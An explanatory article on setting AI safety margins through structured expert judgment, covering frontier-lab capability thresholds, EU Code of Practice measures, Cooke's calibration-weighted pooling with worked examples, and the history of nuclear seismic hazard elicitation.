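# Structured expert judgment for setting AI safety margins without a capability model

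## What an AI safety margin is and why experts are asked to set it

A safety margin for an AI system is the gap that a developer or regulator keeps between the ability the system shows in tests and the level they judge dangerous. Engineers keep similar margins in bridges and aircraft, where they can usually calculate how a part will behave under load. For AI, nobody has a tested way to calculate how far a system's real ability exceeds its test result, or how fast that ability will grow. Some researchers therefore propose relying on structured expert judgment, which means asking several experts to quantify their uncertainty under a fixed, documented procedure and combining their answers by a stated rule.

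Developers call the level of ability that triggers action a capability threshold. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the framework for catastrophic risks from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines it as a level of ability, specified in advance, at which existing safeguards no longer suffice and the company must move to stronger ones. One of its thresholds concerned a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This threshold is based on uplift, which is how much access to an AI system raises a person's success or speed at a task, compared with the same person without it. Researchers estimate uplift by giving one group the system, withholding it from a similar group, and comparing their results.

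Developers set their thresholds at different levels and even in different units. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared what three companies had written about cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework based its threshold on additional expected harm at severe scale. OpenAI's April 2025 framework based its threshold on what the model can do, such as automating whole operations against reasonably well defended targets. The same model could cross OpenAI's "High" threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic had no cyber threshold after February 2026.

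Suppose a developer tests each new model on 100 hacking exercises and has decided that a model able to solve 60 of them needs stronger safeguards. A new model solves 52, eight below the threshold. The developer has to judge whether that gap is large enough to go without the stronger safeguards.

### What the margin has to cover

The answer depends partly on what a score of 60 means for real harm. The developer may have put the threshold in the wrong place. A criminal gang might get all it needs from a model that solves 45 exercises, or nothing useful from one that solves 80. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that a capability score is an input to a risk estimate, and that developers too often treat it as the estimate itself. The score leaves out who the attackers are, which targets they choose and how the harm comes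 about.

A formula that Anterola and colleagues use shows how much is missing. They write the expected yearly harm from one type of attack as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the average harm when it does. The contribution of AI is the value of this product with AI minus its value without. A hacking test bears most directly on P, and even there the link is loose. The best public evidence the authors found was a simulated break-in to a corporate network in 32 steps, which they do not regard as a direct estimate of how often real criminals would succeed. They filled in the formula with their own assumptions, labelled them as illustrations, and said that a mature version should replace them with estimates from a structured expert procedure, incident records and audited measurements. For biological weapons they judged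 the evidence too thin to support any number.

The developer must also allow for ability that the test failed to bring out. A model may score 52 with the testers' tools and 63 with better ones. It may refuse a dangerous request that it has the knowledge to fulfil, and a thief could train the refusals away. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) acknowledged that testers cannot put a true upper bound on what a generative model can do. In its tests of autonomy, the company therefore counted a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten attempts, reasoning that someone could probably improve such a model until it succeeded far more often. AI testers call drawing out a model's full ability "elicitation", a word that decision analysts also use for obtaining numerical judgments from people.

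A model can also become more capable before the next test. After its release, users find better prompts and build better software around it, and the developer keeps training. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic scheduled new comprehensive testing after six months' worth of such improvements. It counted them in calendar months because it had no metric for their effect on ability.

A capability model would remove much of this doubt. Such a model is quantitative and tested, and it predicts what an AI system can do, or will be able to do, from measurable inputs such as the computing power used to train it. To validate one for dangerous abilities, researchers would need test scores for many past systems, a record of what people later managed to do with each, and successful predictions about systems outside the original data. Very little of that record exists. Touzet and colleagues point to the technology's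 short history, outsiders' lack of access to the systems, and the way developers make them. Training fits billions of internal values to data, so developers have no blueprint from which to derive a system's behaviour. Touzet and colleagues also say that researchers still have to produce a validated link between laboratory tests and real-world risk.

### A numerical buffer and its replacement

Anthropic once tried to quantify the margin, saying in September 2023 that it aimed for a safety buffer of 6× in effective compute. Effective compute is roughly the computing power a developer would have needed to train a given model if training methods had not improved, so it measures better methods and bigger computers on one scale. The company committed to testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute.

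Let C be the effective compute at which a model becomes dangerous. With a 6× buffer, the warning test should trigger at C/6. If a model falls just short of triggering it, its effective compute can grow at most fourfold before the next test, to 4C/6, or two thirds of the dangerous level. The remaining factor of 1.5 lets the company continue training while the evaluations run.

The weak point is C. Placing a test at a sixth of the dangerous level requires knowing where that level lies and how ability rises on the way to it, and nobody has such a capability model. The 6× factor also dealt with growth from one test to the next and barely addressed what a score means for harm.

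Anthropic withdrew the figure in October 2024. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluations was not mature enough for "confident predictions about the precise buffer". The company instead required a written case that a model was far enough below each threshold. This case had to include what the company called informal forecasts of how much widely available techniques for drawing out ability would improve and how the model would score on the same tasks at the next round. If staff could not make the case, the company would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. For a model just below a threshold, like the one that solved 52 exercises, the officer in charge could also allow less than the usual fourfold growth before stronger protections were in place.

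The version of Anthropic's policy in force from July 2026 relies even more on expert judgment. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report in which its specialists argue how large the remaining risk is and whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It has used expert judgment to set the margin since 2024, but the policy has no fixed procedure for obtaining that judgment as numbers and checking it afterwards.

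### What the EU Code of Practice requires

European rules leave a similar gap. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, broadly those that could cause large-scale harm across society. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply. Its Safety and Security chapter, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explicitly requires a safety margin.

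Measure 4.1 requires companies that sign the Code to define measurable risk tiers, based on model capabilities, for each systemic risk. At least one tier must be one that the model has not reached. For risks outside a core list, companies may use other criteria if tiers do not suit. They then decide whether the risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin". The margin must be appropriate for the risk and account for "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in the sources of risk, the assessments and the safeguards. The drafters' examples include capability improvements after the assessment, tests that fail to draw out a model's full ability, and users who circumvent the safeguards.

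The measure explicitly mentions growth and hidden ability. It does not mention the step from test score to real harm, though this presumably falls under the limitations of assessments. Another of its examples is that the margin should reflect the historical accuracy of similar assessments. A company can do this only if it has kept a record of earlier judgments that somebody can compare with what happened. The measure gives no formula or minimum size for the margin.

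Measure 1.1 also requires a signatory to estimate, for each risk with tiers, when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The estimate may be given as "time ranges or probability distributions", and may draw on aggregate forecasts, surveys and other estimates that the company produces with other providers. The company must justify the estimate, including its underlying assumptions and uncertainties. An expert panel would fit this wording well, but a single date range from the company's own staff, with reasons, seems to fit it too. Neither measure requires the company to derive its margin from this estimate, although both concern the same growth in capability.

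The rules on risk estimates are looser still. Measure 3.4 calls for the probability and severity of harm, but a signatory may express these as a qualitative score such as "moderate", which can't be used to compute a distance. Under Measure 7.2, the signatory must then give the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, details of the margins it used and the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for going ahead would no longer hold. The public will see little of this because, as CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains, providers need to publish only summaries, and only under limited conditions. Providers also set their own level of acceptable risk.

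The Code of Practice is voluntary, and its text says that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. CSET describes its legal effect more strongly, saying that adherence brings a "presumption of conformity" with the Act. The Act binds signatories and non-signatories alike, and GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that the Code also informs how the Commission assesses companies that comply by another route.

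Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Since then, the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, 2026, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The July 2025 measures were still in use that autumn, since the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, relies on Measure 1.1 for the contents of a company's framework. But officials may not be able to judge a company's forecasts. The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting warned in July 2025, in a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety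 & Security Chapter*, that nobody at the AI Office had the job of scanning the frontier of AI development, and they urged the office to set up a foresight unit.

### From opinions to quantiles

A company that has to fill in the missing number will ask experts. How it asks matters a great deal, because an answer like "We think the model is comfortably below the threshold" may mean a one-in-five chance of trouble to one expert and one in a thousand to another, and no later event will prove either of them wrong.

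The usual remedy is to ask for quantiles. A quantile is a value below which the truth lies with a stated probability. For example, an expert could be asked how many exercises the model that solved 52 will solve at the next test, with the best tools then available. The expert might give 53 as the 5th percentile, 58 as the 50th and 71 as the 95th. This expert would then see a 5 percent chance of a result below 53, even odds either side of 58, and a 5 percent chance of more than 71. The threshold of 60 lies well inside that range, so the answer gives no reason to think a margin of eight is enough.

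Another expert gives 54, 56 and 59. The threshold lies outside this range, so the margin looks adequate. The narrower range may reflect better knowledge or merely more confidence, and the developer cannot tell which from a single answer.

A series of answers can show whether an expert is well calibrated, meaning that the truth falls where the expert said it would about as often as their stated probabilities imply. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile should contain the truth nine times in ten, so over 20 questions a well calibrated expert should capture about 18 of the answers. An expert who captures only 11 is overconfident, giving ranges that are too narrow for what they know. This is more serious for a safety margin than in most fields, because the margin depends on the upper end of the range and overconfidence lowers it. Calibration is not sufficient on its own, since an expert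 who answers "between 0 and 100" every time will always capture the truth but provide no useful information.

Structured expert judgment follows rules set in advance, unlike a round of calls to trusted specialists. The analyst words each question so that it has a definite answer, puts the same questions to every expert, records their reasoning along with their numbers, and chooses how to combine the numbers before seeing any of them. Anthropic's informal forecasts had no such published rules. The Code of Practice lists expert interviews and panels among the ways to gather information about a risk, but does not specify how to conduct them. Touzet and colleagues recommend structured elicitation with calibration for AI risk, though they also count "scalable, calibrated expert judgment" among the methods that still need development.

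Choosing the panel is difficult because the relevant knowledge is spread across fields. A virologist may know what stops amateurs from growing a virus but have little idea what next year's AI models will do, while an AI researcher may have the opposite gap. Many AI elicitations therefore include superforecasters, who are generalist forecasters with a proven record of accurate predictions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues gave this name to roughly the top 2 percent of the volunteers they had recruited for a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Superforecasters are practiced at assigning probabilities, but their accuracy was measured mostly on questions about politics and economics that resolved within a year or so. It is far from clear that their skill extends to laboratory work or to abilities that no AI system has yet shown.

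Analysts disagree about how to handle differences between experts. In Cooke's classical model, the analyst gives more weight to experts who did well on questions with known answers. The SSHAC process, which grew out of earthquake studies for nuclear sites, relies on documented debate and is meant to represent the whole range of technically defensible views.

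## How Cooke's classical model scores and combines experts

When one expert expects the next hacking score to lie between 53 and 71 and another expects 54 to 59, the developer needs to know whose range to trust more. The mathematician Roger Cooke published the classical model for this purpose in 1991. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) lists applications to nuclear safety, food-borne disease and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

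### Seed questions and the accuracy score

Each expert answers two sets of questions. The target questions are the ones the decision depends on, such as how many of the 100 hacking exercises the model will solve next time. The seed questions come from the same field, but the analyst knows the answers or soon will. For example, an AI panel might be asked how recent models scored on tests whose results the developers have not yet published. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, pass on the advice that questions about the future make better seeds than questions about the past. Questions from the experts' own field are also better than those from a neighbouring one, though they may be harder to write.

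For every question, the expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert's probabilities are right, the truth falls into the intervals with probabilities

p = (p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄) = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)

The analyst counts how many of the N true answers fell into each interval and divides by N, which gives the observed frequencies s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄). With 20 seed questions, the counts should be close to 1, 9, 9 and 1.

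Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, measures the gap between s and p by their relative information:

I(s | p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and an empty interval contributes zero. The result is zero when the frequencies match the stated probabilities exactly, and it grows as they move apart. The analyst then computes the test statistic

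T = 2N × I(s | p)

If the true answers fall into the intervals independently and with the stated probabilities, T approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard curve in statistics. The approximation improves as N grows. The statistical accuracy score, which many authors call the calibration score, is the probability of getting a value at least as large as T from that curve:

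Cal = P(χ²₃ ≥ T)

An expert's calibration score is a p-value, the chance that an expert whose probabilities were right would do at least this badly through bad luck. A score near 1 means the true answers fit the expert's probabilities well, while a score near 0 means bad luck is not a believable explanation for the poor fit.

Suppose three experts answer 20 seed questions. Expert A's counts are exactly 1, 9, 9, 1, so T is 0 and the score is 1. Expert C's counts are 5, 5, 4, 6, which means that 11 true answers fell outside ranges that should have missed only two. The frequencies are 0.25, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.30, and

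I(s | p) = 0.25 ln(0.25/0.05) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.45) + 0.20 ln(0.20/0.45) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.05) = 0.402 − 0.147 − 0.162 + 0.538 = 0.631

Multiplying by 2N = 40 gives expert C a T of about 25.2 and a score of about 0.00001. Expert B is also overconfident, but less so. B's counts of 3, 7, 7, 3 mean six missed answers, which give a T of 6.1 and a score of 0.10. C missed five more answers than B, which cut C's score by a factor of more than 7,000.

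Many real experts do about as badly as C. Of the 516 experts in the 49 studies that Cooke and colleagues examined, only 133 scored above 0.05, the usual threshold in statistical tests. The best and worst scores in a single study generally differed by a factor of 10,000 or more.

Cooke's score applies to an expert's whole set of answers, whereas most scoring rules mark each answer separately and add up the marks. *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) shows how adding up marks can go wrong. Under the usual rules, an expert who gives a 50 percent chance of heads for each of 100 coin tosses gets the same total whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times. Cooke's score depends on the overall frequencies, so 100 heads would count as a clear failure.

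The score also counts a true answer just above the 95th percentile the same as one ten times higher, although the difference would matter a great deal to a developer setting a safety margin. Analysts often use only ten seed questions, so an outer interval should contain half an answer on average. Cooke accepts that ten questions reveal only gross differences between experts, but defends the number as a compromise because most panels contain such differences. Williams and colleagues cite an estimate that an analyst would need 1,546 judgments to detect a difference of 0.1 in calibration.

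### Information, weights and the cut-off

Since calibration is not enough on its own, the method also rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest interval from L to U that contains every expert's percentiles, and the true answer if it is known. The analyst then extends this interval by k percent at each end:

L* = L − k(U − L)/100 and U* = U + k(U − L)/100

This is the background range. The analyst spreads each expert's probability evenly within each of the four intervals, with the outer ones ending at L* and U*. If r₁ to r₄ are the shares of the background range that the four intervals take up, the expert's information on that question is

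I(f | g) = p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

where f is the expert's distribution and g is a flat distribution over the whole background range. The information score, Inf, is the average over all the seed questions. For quantities that span several orders of magnitude, the analyst can do the same with logarithms.

Suppose the two forecasts of the next hacking score came from A and C. A gave 53, 58 and 71 as the three percentiles, and C gave 54, 56 and 59. B gives 54, 57 and 65. Together these values span 53 to 71, so with k at 10 the background range is 51.2 to 72.8. On this question A's information is 0.12, B's is 0.47 and C's is 1.07. C's is highest because C gave the narrowest range, whether or not the truth falls inside it.

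The weight guards against this by multiplying the two scores:

w = Cal × Inf if Cal ≥ α, and w = 0 otherwise

where α is a cut-off. Dividing each expert's weight by the sum of all the weights gives that expert's share. Accuracy dominates the product because it varies so much more. According to Cooke, information scores within a panel typically differ by a factor of less than three, and an expert has to halve the width of a range to roughly double the information in it. In the table, the information scores are assumed averages over the 20 seed questions, and there is no cut-off yet.

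| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers in each interval | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 5, 5, 4, 6 |
| Test statistic T | 0 | 6.1 | 25.2 |
| Accuracy score Cal | 1 | 0.10 | 0.00001 |
| Information score Inf (assumed) | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Share of the weight | 86% | 14% | 0.002% |

C's ranges are twice as informative as A's, but this makes almost no difference. Equal weighting would have given C a third of the total weight.

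The cut-off is meant to make the scoring rule strictly proper, which means that an expert can get the best expected score only by stating their true beliefs. Cooke proves that the product of the two scores has this property in the long run, provided that experts below some cut-off get no weight. The proof assumes that the expert regards the questions as independent, and 10 or 20 seed questions may be far too few for the long-run result to apply.

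The theory does not say how high the cut-off should be. Some analysts fix it at 0.05 or 0.01, and others set it so low that everyone keeps some weight. In the example, a cut-off of 0.05 removes C, and anything above B's score leaves A alone. The third option is to choose the cut-off that gives the best combined forecast. For this the analyst needs the pool, which is the weighted average of the experts' distributions:

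f_pool = (w_A f_A + w_B f_B + w_C f_C) / (w_A + w_B + w_C)

The analyst treats the pool as a virtual expert, which Cooke calls the decision maker. For each possible cut-off, the analyst reads the pool's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for every seed question, counts how many true answers fell in each range those percentiles define, and multiplies the pool's accuracy score by its information score. The analyst then uses the cut-off with the highest product.

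Cooke rejects the simpler method of searching directly for the weights that give the pool its highest score because, on real data, such weights generally fail to reflect how well the individual experts did. An expert's influence would then look haphazard, and experts might be tempted to tilt their answers towards the outcome they want.

Optimising the cut-off often leaves only one or two experts with any weight. Cooke argues that this does not reject the others, because the remaining experts already capture what they contributed and the study still records their reasoning. Even so, a developer may be uneasy about a safety margin that rests on one person chosen for doing well on ten questions. Simulations in Calleo's *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) give this worry some support. In panels of eight experts with 20 seed questions, weights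 without a cut-off clearly beat equal weights on new questions, while optimised weights did little or no better than equal weights. In real studies, Cooke and colleagues found that performance weights usually beat equal weights on seed questions held back for testing.

The analyst can also vary the weights by question, replacing each expert's average information score with their information score for that question. A's range for the next hacking score was very wide, so with a cut-off of 0.05 A's share on this question would fall from 86 to 70 percent. These item weights can reduce experts' influence on questions they know less about, but only if the experts recognise which questions those are. Cooke reports anecdotal evidence that experts get better at recognising this with training.

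With the shares in the table and a cut-off of 0.05, the pool gives a 42 percent chance that the model will reach the threshold of 60 exercises at the next test. The 95th percentile is about 71. Equal weights would give 27 percent and a 95th percentile of about 69.

### Why the method averages distributions

A quicker way to combine experts is to average their percentiles. For the hacking question, this gives 53.7, 57 and 65. The upper end is four exercises lower than in the equally weighted pool, although both methods weight the experts equally.

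Cooke and colleagues use a more extreme case to show the problem. One expert gives a range from 0 to 1 and another from 10 to 11. Averaging their percentiles produces a range from 5 to 6, which both experts considered very unlikely. It is also as narrow as either expert's own range, as if the two had agreed. Averaging their distributions instead produces a range from roughly 0 to 11.

The general result concerns variance, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. In *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022), the two methods compare as follows for equally weighted experts:

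variance of the pooled distributions = average of the experts' variances + variance of the experts' means

variance of the averaged quantiles ≤ average of the experts' variances

Disagreement between the experts therefore widens the pooled distribution but not the range between the averaged quantiles. If the second expert had said 1,000 to 1,001, the averaged range would still be one unit wide. Losing this information is a serious drawback when setting a safety margin, because disagreement among well-informed people is often the best sign of how little anyone knows.

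Cooke also compared the methods on the seed questions of 49 studies. Averaged quantiles scored below 0.05 for accuracy in 28 studies and below 0.001 in 15. Equally weighted pools scored below 0.05 in two studies and performance-weighted pools in three. The performance weights had an advantage because they were set and tested on the same seed questions. Equal weights had no such advantage, so it is fairer to compare averaged quantiles with the equally weighted pools.

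Averaging can also make the central estimate less accurate. In the same data, the average of the experts' medians missed by 1,472 times the true value on average, compared with 3.8 times for the median of the equally weighted pool. A few enormous misses account for most of this gap, and the geometric means of the errors are much closer, at 0.63 and 0.43. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that errors in expert point forecasts seem to be very fat-tailed, so huge errors are fairly common. Averages of such forecasts may never converge, however many experts an analyst adds.

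There is also a case for averaging experts' quantiles instead of their probabilities. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, show that the two methods give the same mean and that averaged quantiles are always sharper. Using professional forecasts of economic growth and inflation, they argue that averaged quantiles can give the better forecast even when the probability pool is overconfident. Yu, Taylor and Meng, in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, note that pooled distributions can be too wide. This is a real drawback if the experts are individually well calibrated and differ only a little. It is probably a smaller worry for a panel on AI capabilities, where experts may disagree completely and a range that is too narrow could put people in danger.

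Averaging quantiles does make sense for interpolation. Cooke gives the example of a pollution plume. Experts have judged its spread at 10 and 20 kilometres, and the analyst wants a figure for 15. Pooling the two distributions could produce more uncertainty at 15 kilometres than at 20, which would be absurd. A developer who has forecasts for March and September but needs one for June has much the same problem.

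### When the seed questions are related

The accuracy score relies on the true answers falling into the intervals independently. Cooke presents this independence as something the client wants from the experts. An expert who would widen later ranges after seeing the first few answers still had something to learn, and the client wants experts who don't need to learn from the exercise.

But the answers to seed questions can be correlated even when an expert's probabilities are right. Suppose 12 of the 20 questions ask how one new AI model will score on different tests. If the model turns out to be unusually strong, its scores may exceed the expert's 95th percentile on most of them. The expert made one mistake, underestimating the model, but the formula counts each miss as an independent mistake. Such clusters are likely in AI panels because a few models and training methods account for most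 of the results.

In October 2026, Calleo published a correction. It starts from the design effect δ, which measures how much more the observed frequencies vary than they would with independent questions:

δ = (N/3) × [Var(s₁)/p₁ + Var(s₂)/p₂ + Var(s₃)/p₃ + Var(s₄)/p₄]

Var(s₁) is the variance that the first frequency would show over many similar sets of seed questions, for an expert whose probabilities are right, and likewise for the others. With independent questions δ equals 1. The effective number of seed questions is

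N_eff = N/δ

and the simplest corrected score replaces N with N_eff:

Cal = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N_eff × I(s | p)) = P(χ²₃ ≥ T/δ)

Existing software allows this adjustment through a setting called calibration power. Analysts had no statistical basis for choosing its value, and Calleo shows that it should be 1/δ. Other versions of the correction use simulation and work better when there are few questions.

In the example, a design effect of 2 would mean the 20 questions provide only as much information as 10. A's score would stay at 1, B's would rise from 0.10 to 0.38, and C's would rise from 0.00001 to about 0.006. With the cut-off at 0.05, C would still get no weight, but B's share of the weight would rise from 14 to 36 percent.

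To estimate δ, the analyst describes each seed question by attributes such as the quantity, the region and the period. Calleo assumes that the correlation between two different questions i and j falls as they differ in more attributes:

ρᵢⱼ = ν exp(−hᵢⱼ/φ)

Here hᵢⱼ is the number of attributes in which the two questions differ, ν is the correlation between questions that share every attribute, and φ controls how fast the correlation falls. The analyst estimates ν and φ from the rank order of where the true values fell within each expert's distributions. Using ranks prevents an expert's general bias or overconfidence from being mistaken for dependence. For an AI panel, natural attributes would be the model, the date and the type of test.

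Calleo simulated experts whose probabilities were exactly right. With 20 independent seed questions, 4.3 percent of them scored below 0.05, close to the expected 5 percent. Under the strongest dependence simulated, the share rose to 24.8 percent, and a corrected score reduced it to 10.3 percent. With 100 questions and the same strong dependence, 68.4 percent of these experts scored below 0.05. Adding questions from the same source made the problem worse because apparent evidence grew much faster than real evidence. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them can provide more evidence than about 15 independent questions.

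Even the corrected score can miss most overconfident experts when the seed questions are dependent. Calleo simulated experts whose 90 percent ranges were only 65 percent as wide as they should have been. With 30 independent seed questions, 65 percent of these experts scored below 0.05. Under fairly strong dependence, only 34 percent had a corrected score below 0.05, even when the dependence was known exactly.

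Calleo then applied assumed design effects to 45 published studies. A design effect of 1.25 moved more than 5 percent of the weight in 29 percent of the studies, and a design effect of 2 did so in 44 percent. The same expert usually kept the most weight. In three studies with clearly related questions, Calleo estimated the dependence from the data. The 21 seed questions in the study on political violence were worth about 11 independent ones, the 18 in the study on terrorism and conflict about 13, and the 20 in the study on oil and economic growth about 11.

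In the oil study, the original method gave all the weight to one expert, who scored 0.011. The correction raised this expert's score to 0.107 and gave a second expert 16.5 percent of the weight. In the study of political violence, all 15 experts scored below 0.001 before the correction, and the panel as a whole still looked poorly calibrated after it.

These estimates depend heavily on the analyst's choices. Under other reasonable assumptions, the 21 questions on political violence were worth anywhere from 8 to 15. The estimates are uncertain because all the experts face a single set of true answers. If most of the answers come out higher than an expert predicted, the expert may have been biased, or one shared surprise may have raised many answers at once, and the answers alone cannot fully separate the two explanations. Past data on the same quantities would help. Such data often exist for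 environmental and economic quantities, but comparable records of AI test scores cover only a few years.

Correcting the scores did not improve the pool in Calleo's simulations. Under strong dependence, the pool's forecasts on new questions were slightly worse with the corrected scores than with the original ones, because the original scores penalized experts more harshly and most of those experts deserved it. Calleo therefore recommends using the corrected weights as a sensitivity check and reporting the effective number of seed questions alongside the actual number.

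## How nuclear seismic hazard studies use experts

Cooke's method works only if the analyst can find good seed questions. Finding them is difficult for earthquake hazard at nuclear plants, because the shaking that could damage a reactor may occur less than once in ten thousand years. Analysts in this field instead use a process named after the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), in which experts debate the data and competing models before anyone settles on probabilities. The committee began work in 1993, after two large studies had given very different estimates for the same American plants.

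### Two estimates for the same plants

In 1982 the US Geological Survey said that an earthquake like the one in Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886 might happen elsewhere along the eastern seaboard. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to estimate the hazard at 69 plant sites east of the Rocky Mountains. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the power industry's research body, made its own estimates for 56 of these sites.

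Livermore recruited 11 experts on where and how often earthquakes occur, and five on ground motion, meaning how strongly the ground shakes at a given distance from an earthquake. The NRC's *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies* (2012) reports that these experts answered written questionnaires, had no workshops and were given little encouragement to compare views. EPRI formed six teams, each with a seismologist, a geologist and a geophysicist, gave them a shared database and brought them together in workshops. EPRI's own analysts chose and weighted the ground-motion models.

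The National Research Council, which reviewed the committee's work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reported that the two studies ranked the sites in roughly the same order. But Livermore's mean hazards were consistently higher, in some cases by orders of magnitude. The medians were much closer, according to the committee's report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997).

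To see how the means could differ so much more than the medians, it helps to know how analysts calculate a seismic hazard curve. The curve gives the yearly chance that shaking at a site will exceed each possible level. For a level a, analysts add up the contributions of all the earthquakes that could affect the site:

λ(a) = ν₁ × P₁(a) + ν₂ × P₂(a) + …

Here ν₁ is the average number of earthquakes per year of one particular size and distance, and P₁(a) is the chance that such an earthquake shakes the site harder than a. Suppose a nearby fault produces a strong earthquake every 1,000 years on average, with a 30 percent chance of exceeding 0.2 g at the site, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A distant fault produces a larger earthquake every 5,000 years on average, with a 10 percent chance of exceeding 0.2 g. Shaking at the site then exceeds 0.2 g an average of 0.001 × 0.3 + 0.0002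 × 0.1 = 0.00032 times per year, or about once in 3,100 years. Repeating the sum for other levels of shaking gives the rest of the curve.

Experts disagree about earthquake rates and the resulting shaking, and each set of assumptions produces its own hazard curve, so a study reports a mean curve and several percentiles. The table gives Livermore's revised figures for a plant in Arkansas, taken from Sobel's *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (1994). Each entry is the yearly chance, in millionths, of shaking stronger than the level listed.

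| Peak acceleration | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 g | 78 | 540 | 2,010 | 1,273 |
| 0.15 g | 6.0 | 56 | 304 | 202 |
| 0.31 g | 0.8 | 10 | 74 | 49 |
| 0.51 g | 0.1 | 2.3 | 20 | 14 |
| 1.02 g | 0.003 | 0.17 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

The mean is about twice the median in the top row and ten times the median in the bottom row. When estimates span several orders of magnitude, the largest ones largely determine the mean. If four experts put the yearly chance of some level of shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 100, the median is 1 in 100,000 but the mean is about 1 in 500.

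### How much one expert mattered

The NRC's guidelines report that one of the five members of Livermore's ground-motion panel gave estimates well outside the range of the other four, and that this had a large effect on the mean.

Risk Engineering, Inc.'s *Seismic Hazard Evaluation for the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant* (1991), a study of a uranium enrichment plant in Kentucky, allows a rough check. It gives Livermore's results with and without ground-motion Expert 5, evidently the same person. For rock, the shaking with a median yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 was 0.31 g with Expert 5 and 0.25 g without. EPRI's figure was 0.21 g, so leaving out one expert closed 60 percent of the gap. For soil, it closed the whole gap at 1 in 1,000 but less than half of it at 1 in 5,000. These are medians for a single site, and the outlier probably affected the mean more.

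However, Expert 5 is only part of the explanation. In 1992 and 1993 Livermore questioned its experts again, this time in individual interviews and with better background material. According to Sobel, this reduced the mean hazard at 0.2 g by a factor of 5 to 30. The new answers about earthquake rates alone reduced it about fivefold. The new ground-motion answers, which came from the whole panel, reduced it by a factor of 1 to 10, depending on the site.

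The original questions about earthquake rates had a technical flaw. Seismologists describe the yearly number N of earthquakes of at least magnitude m by

log₁₀ N(m) = a − b × m

Livermore had asked the experts for a and b, with an uncertainty range for each, but had not dealt properly with the correlation between them. Suppose an expert's best estimates are a = 3 and b = 1, which imply a magnitude 7 earthquake every 10,000 years. The expert might also consider a = 3.5 or b = 0.8 possible. Together, those two values would make magnitude 7 earthquakes about 80 times more frequent. They would also imply two earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more every year, instead of one per decade. Records of small earthquakes would usually rule this out, but Livermore never showed the experts what their answers implied.

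In the new interviews, Livermore asked the experts directly for the number of earthquakes above two chosen magnitudes and showed them curves based on past earthquakes. The experts' best estimates hardly changed, but their uncertainty shrank considerably at all magnitudes. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two studies had therefore come from how Livermore had asked its questions.

The National Research Council considered the remaining differences small enough to count as satisfactory agreement. However, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission notes in its guidelines that Livermore's means remained systematically higher for yearly chances between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, the range that usually contributes most to the risk at a nuclear plant.

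### Roles, levels and workshops

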